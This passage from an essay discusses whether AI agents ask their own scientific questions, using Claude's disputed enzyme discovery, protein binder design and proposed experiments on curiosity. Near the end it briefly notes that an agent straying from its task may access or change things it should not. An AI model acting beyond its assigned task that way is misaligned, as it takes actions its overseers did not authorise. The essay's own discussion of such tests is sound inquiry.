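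The agent's question about the repeats was not in the brief or, as far as anyone has reported, in the harness. Yoon and colleagues point out that an ordinary search program sorts sequences by features somebody chose in advance, so it misses any oddity nobody thought to include. The agent's later steps also depended on what it had just seen, since it had nothing to count until it saw a pattern. But the brief called for new systems, so following up an oddity was part of the assignment, and the question about the repeats was a sub-question, though an unusually open one.

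One success in one search doesn't show how often the agents notice oddities or how often they raise false alarms. To measure the first rate, the researchers could insert invented repeats, or some other strange arrangement, beside a few hundred ordinary enzymes and count how many the agents report. They would also need to count false alarms in untouched DNA.

### The dispute with Copenhagen

Anthropic and its critics disagree about how much of this Claude did. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) collects several other statements. Anthropic also wrote that its scientists' "involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that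 the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". Yoon and colleagues describe a search without human intervention, followed by a phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

These accounts are compatible if "the discovery" means only the search, but harder to reconcile if it includes the later analysis, because directing an analysis is more than writing a prompt and doing laboratory work. The later work matters because scientists found in the laboratory that cells produce a set of distinct short RNAs from the repeats, which is much of the reason to think the array has a function.

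Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and said it had known about the repeats for more than a year. According to Bot Mutiny, the team first came across the enzymes in 2022 and nicknamed them "jumbotrons", after the unusually large viruses that carry them, but had not published its findings. The team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. The photo caption in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) summarizes the complaint as a team sharing its research with Claude and then finding that Claude's discovery matched it. Mestre worried that "this information was used to train future versions of the models".

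Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to such transcripts. Neither side has published evidence that settles the dispute.

Whether Claude inquired doesn't depend on whether it was first. Two people can work out the same thing independently, and both have found something out. If the Copenhagen team did notice the same repeats independently, that is some evidence that the repeats were worth noticing. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told *The New York Times* that many researchers already knew about these systems.

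Mestre's worry about training matters to whether Claude inquired, and so does how far people guided the search. If the model had absorbed the team's notes in training, the agent may have recognised the repeats as something a biologist had already found exciting. If people had steered the search, the agent's detour may have been their idea. Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence against the first possibility by tracing the agent's behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. A general sensitivity to repeats would explain how the agent saw the pattern without any memory of jumbotrons, but not why it treated the pattern as worth reporting. Repeating the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team began using Claude would test the suspicion about training. Publishing the full transcript, including every message from a person, would mostly settle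 how far people steered the search.

The agent also can't tell a new finding from one that somebody already knows but hasn't published, because it checks findings against published work. Human researchers have the same difficulty, but they can also learn about unpublished work at conferences.

Other biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington, who wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Nobody yet knows what ART does, and Yoon and colleagues haven't shown that its enzyme is active. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer who reviewed the work for Anthropic, called it "genuinely intriguing". The two opinions are compatible, because the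 search produced a good question and people are now doing most of the work of answering it. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* ("AI agents independently discover an unknown enzyme system"), reports that Anthropic described much the same division of labour, in which the AI searched, screened and organised hypotheses while human scientists did the experiments.

### Proteins and a slower kind of evidence

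In a separate project, Anthropic asked Claude to design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Two outside companies made and tested the designs. Claude produced successful binders for 14 of the 15 targets, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*.

Anthropic gave its Claude models the protein targets, a long prompt, internet access and a large pool of processors, then left them to work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design programs, and screened the candidates they produced. In one version, a session could last 48 hours and use up to 12,500 hours of processor time. Claude was choosing how to reach a target that someone else had picked, although a wrong choice of where to bind could waste the whole session.

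The evidence here came from laboratory tests, which are more demanding than a grader's opinion, and calculation alone could not have settled whether a design binds. Anthropic says that laboratory validation still takes weeks, so Claude couldn't have seen the results for its designs during a 48-hour session. The experiment therefore measures how good Claude's first answers were. To learn whether Claude revises a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it, the researchers would have to tell Claude which designs failed, ask for new ones, and compare them with designs by a copy that received invented results. If both copies changed their designs in the same way, the first would have learned nothing from the real results.

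Adaptyv Bio, one of the testing companies, concludes that Claude is at least expert-level at running protein design tools. In its example of a future use, a researcher developing a cancer drug needs to distinguish two mutated versions of a receptor. Claude would read the papers, find the relevant genes, compare the sequences and design the binders. The researcher would still supply the problem that these tasks are meant to solve.

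### Why a question is worth asking

Choosing the question with the highest expected information gain works in a guessing game, where the goal is fixed, but gives absurd results without a goal. Suppose a town has 1,000 front doors, and each is independently and equally likely to be any of eight colours. Learning one door's colour gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so a survey of them all would yield 3,000 bits. Almost any biologist would rather know the answer to "Do ART's short RNAs guide its enzyme?", which gives at most 1 bit.

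The two questions differ in what their answers would change. If the RNAs do guide the enzyme, biologists might be able to send it where they choose, and they would have many further questions. The door survey might help a paint seller, but it would lead to nothing else. Judging a new question therefore requires predicting what other people could do with the answer, and it may be years before anyone can check the prediction.

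Mathematicians must also make such forecasts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI. Its makers accept that AI systems have already made highly significant contributions on their own, but say that results differ in significance. They used mathematicians' opinions to sort the problems into tiers. Proof checkers cannot make this judgement. In September 2026, after OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a problem with a million-dollar prize, an article in *Scientific American* accepted the solution but asked whether it was the result mathematicians cared about most.

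A model can learn a lot about what experts value by reading their writing. Text prediction should help, since articles explain at length why their questions matter. Yoon and colleagues cite several earlier systems that proposed drug candidates and biological hypotheses which laboratory work later confirmed. Some AI systems can therefore propose worthwhile research questions. It is still unclear how often their proposals are good, and the answer depends heavily on when someone judges them.

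Suppose people rate 100 proposals, of which ten would succeed if carried out. The raters approve 80% of the good proposals and 20% of the bad ones. They therefore approve eight good proposals and 18 bad ones, so 31% of the approved proposals would succeed. Now suppose a model writes 4,000 proposals, of which 1% are good. The same raters approve 32 good ones and 792 bad ones, so only about 4% of the approved proposals would succeed. The raters have approved four times as many good proposals as before, but someone would have to carry out an average of about 26 projects for each one that succeeds.

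Ratings of written ideas can make a source of ideas look much better than it is. An unusual proposal may seem novel because nobody has thought of it, or because everyone who thought of it saw why it would fail. The most useful studies therefore carry out the ideas as well as rating them, as Chenglei Si and colleagues have done with research ideas from language models. Researchers should carry out a random sample, not only the favourites, and the people who judge the results shouldn't know which ideas came from a model.

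The enzyme search dealt with the same problem by filtering. Agents reduced about 200,000 clusters to 19 reports, few enough for people to read. The *MIT Technology Review* article accepts this kind of narrowing as legitimate scientific work, though it is sceptical of the larger claim. If agents keep getting better at filtering, people will spend less time deciding which oddities to examine, but they will still choose among the agents' reports according to what they want to know.

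### Whose question is it?

An agent could propose excellent questions on request without being interested in any of them. Some people think such questions aren't really the agent's own, because a question belongs to someone only if it comes from a need or from intrinsic curiosity. The contrast that Gopnik and her colleagues draw between language models and intrinsically motivated children lends some support to this view. Others reply that evolution and upbringing instilled curiosity in humans too, and that we should judge a system by what it does.

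One argument is that setting one's own questions requires having needs. A thirsty traveller who asks where the well is will stay thirsty if the answer is wrong, but a language model that asks the same question loses nothing whatever the answer is. The model therefore seems to be asking on somebody else's behalf or for no reason.

But many human questions don't arise from this sort of need. People worked on prime numbers for centuries before anyone had a use for them. A defender can answer that curiosity is itself a kind of need, because an unsolved problem bothers a mathematician much as thirst does. That is plausible, but it weakens the defender's position considerably. If being bothered is enough, the need doesn't have to concern survival or a body, and a developer might be able to build something similar into a machine, for example by rewarding it for learning.

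A motive that a model got from its developer could still be the model's own, though someone could object that it would belong to the developer. If a woman loves birds because her father took her to a marsh every Sunday, her questions about birds are still her own.

An upbringing can shape what a person notices for the rest of their life, whereas a manager's order to count herons by Friday gives them a reason that lapses on Friday. The difference between a language model's weights and its context is roughly similar. The comparison with upbringing is fair if the model's weights lead it to follow up oddities in every kind of work without instruction, but the comparison with the manager is better if it does so only when the prompt calls for it.

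One difficulty with the view that only behaviour matters is that behaviour can be an imitation. Training text depicts many curious people, and a model may write "that's odd, let me look into it" because a scientist would. A few transcripts can't rule this out. Defenders of the view can reply that an imitation usually fails in some situations. An actor playing a doctor may sound right on stage but be unable to treat an audience member who collapses. If a system's apparent curiosity survived every change of circumstance, even when being curious put it at a disadvantage and nobody was watching, it is hard to say what would make it an imitation, apart from the absence of a feeling of curiosity. Whether the system has that feeling is a serious question, but watching what it investigates won't answer it.

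### "Find something interesting"

Suppose an agent gets a century of harbour records listing ships, cargoes and weather, with only the instruction "find something interesting". It reports that ships carrying salt arrived late unusually often in years with good herring catches, and that they had been waiting at another port for barrels.

Someone who thinks that questions need a motive would ask who is supposed to find this one interesting. The agent has probably predicted what would interest a reader, and if so, its choice depended on the reader's curiosity. Someone who looks only at behaviour would point out that the prompt mentioned neither salt nor herring, that the question came from the records the agent had found, and that different records would have led to a different question. Both descriptions can be true of an agent that chose the topic itself after the user decided that there should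 be one.

A doctoral student's project often begins this way too. A supervisor gives an equally vague instruction, pays the student, and will judge the result, yet we usually credit the student with the question. If defenders of the motive view say that the question isn't the agent's own because somebody asked for it, they have to say the same about the student's. They would reply that the student was wondering about things before the supervisor spoke and will go on doing so afterwards. That is a good reply, and an experiment could partly settle the dispute by removing the instruction and checking whether the agent still asks questions.

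Real prompts of this kind tend to give more direction. When Anthropic had Claude look for weaknesses in cryptography, at a cost of $100,000 in tokens, its prompts included the reminder that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit", as Willison reports. The researchers set the field and the standard of difficulty but let Claude choose which weakness to pursue. The reminder began with "again", so they had evidently said it before. Perhaps the model kept settling for easier findings, in which case the project's ambition came partly from the researchers, who had to reinforce it.

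Several changes to the harbour task would help show what motivates the agent. The experimenter could tell one copy that the reader is an economist, another that the reader studies fish, and a third that nobody will read the report. If the first two copies choose questions that suit their reader's profession, and the third stops after a few minutes, the agent is serving an audience. If all three pursue the same oddity for about as long, pleasing the reader is a poor explanation for their behaviour. The experimenter could also explain the salt ships in advance. An agent that wants to understand them should then move on, while one that wants a striking story may report them anyway.

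How the agent treats its own findings is also evidence of what it is trying to do. If it compares 1,000 pairs of unrelated quantities, about 50 will appear linked at the usual 5% threshold by chance, and it could report any of them as an interesting result. An agent that is trying to find out what happened in the harbour should test any link it finds on years it hasn't yet examined, and drop the link if it disappears. A capable agent that only needs something interesting to report has less reason to check, and one that checks only when told to is relying on the user's standards.

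The most direct test leaves out the instruction. An agent gets an ordinary task, such as adding up the harbour's fees, with time to spare and permission to use it or stop. The records contain an oddity that doesn't affect the fees. A person doing this job might well look into it, though many wouldn't. An agent that regularly looked into it, checked what it found, and kept a note for next time would be pursuing a question that served no assigned purpose. Companies have reason to discourage this, since they pay for the computing, and an agent that strays from its task may also access or change things it shouldn't. So if current agents rarely do it, that could be another case of training or instructions suppressing something they can do.

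ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI-3 games, has shown interest in testing part of this. When the games came out in March 2026, its co-founder François Chollet said it was already working on ARC-AGI-4 and ARC-AGI-5. Sherwood News' *The toughest AI benchmark just got a whole lot tougher* quotes him as naming continual learning, open-endedness and "autonomous invention" as topics under consideration for future versions, without specifying which version would cover each topic.

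Invention will be harder to score than a game with a hidden goal. In ARC-AGI-3, a designer knows the winning condition and can count the moves. Nobody can write down the correct invention beforehand, so scoring will need either human judges or some measure of what the invention makes possible. A score also gives the system an assigned purpose, so a test of invention could show that a system proposes and builds something new when asked, but not whether it investigates anything unasked. To test that, the designers would have to put something odd in the environment that earns no points and record which systems stop to look at it.
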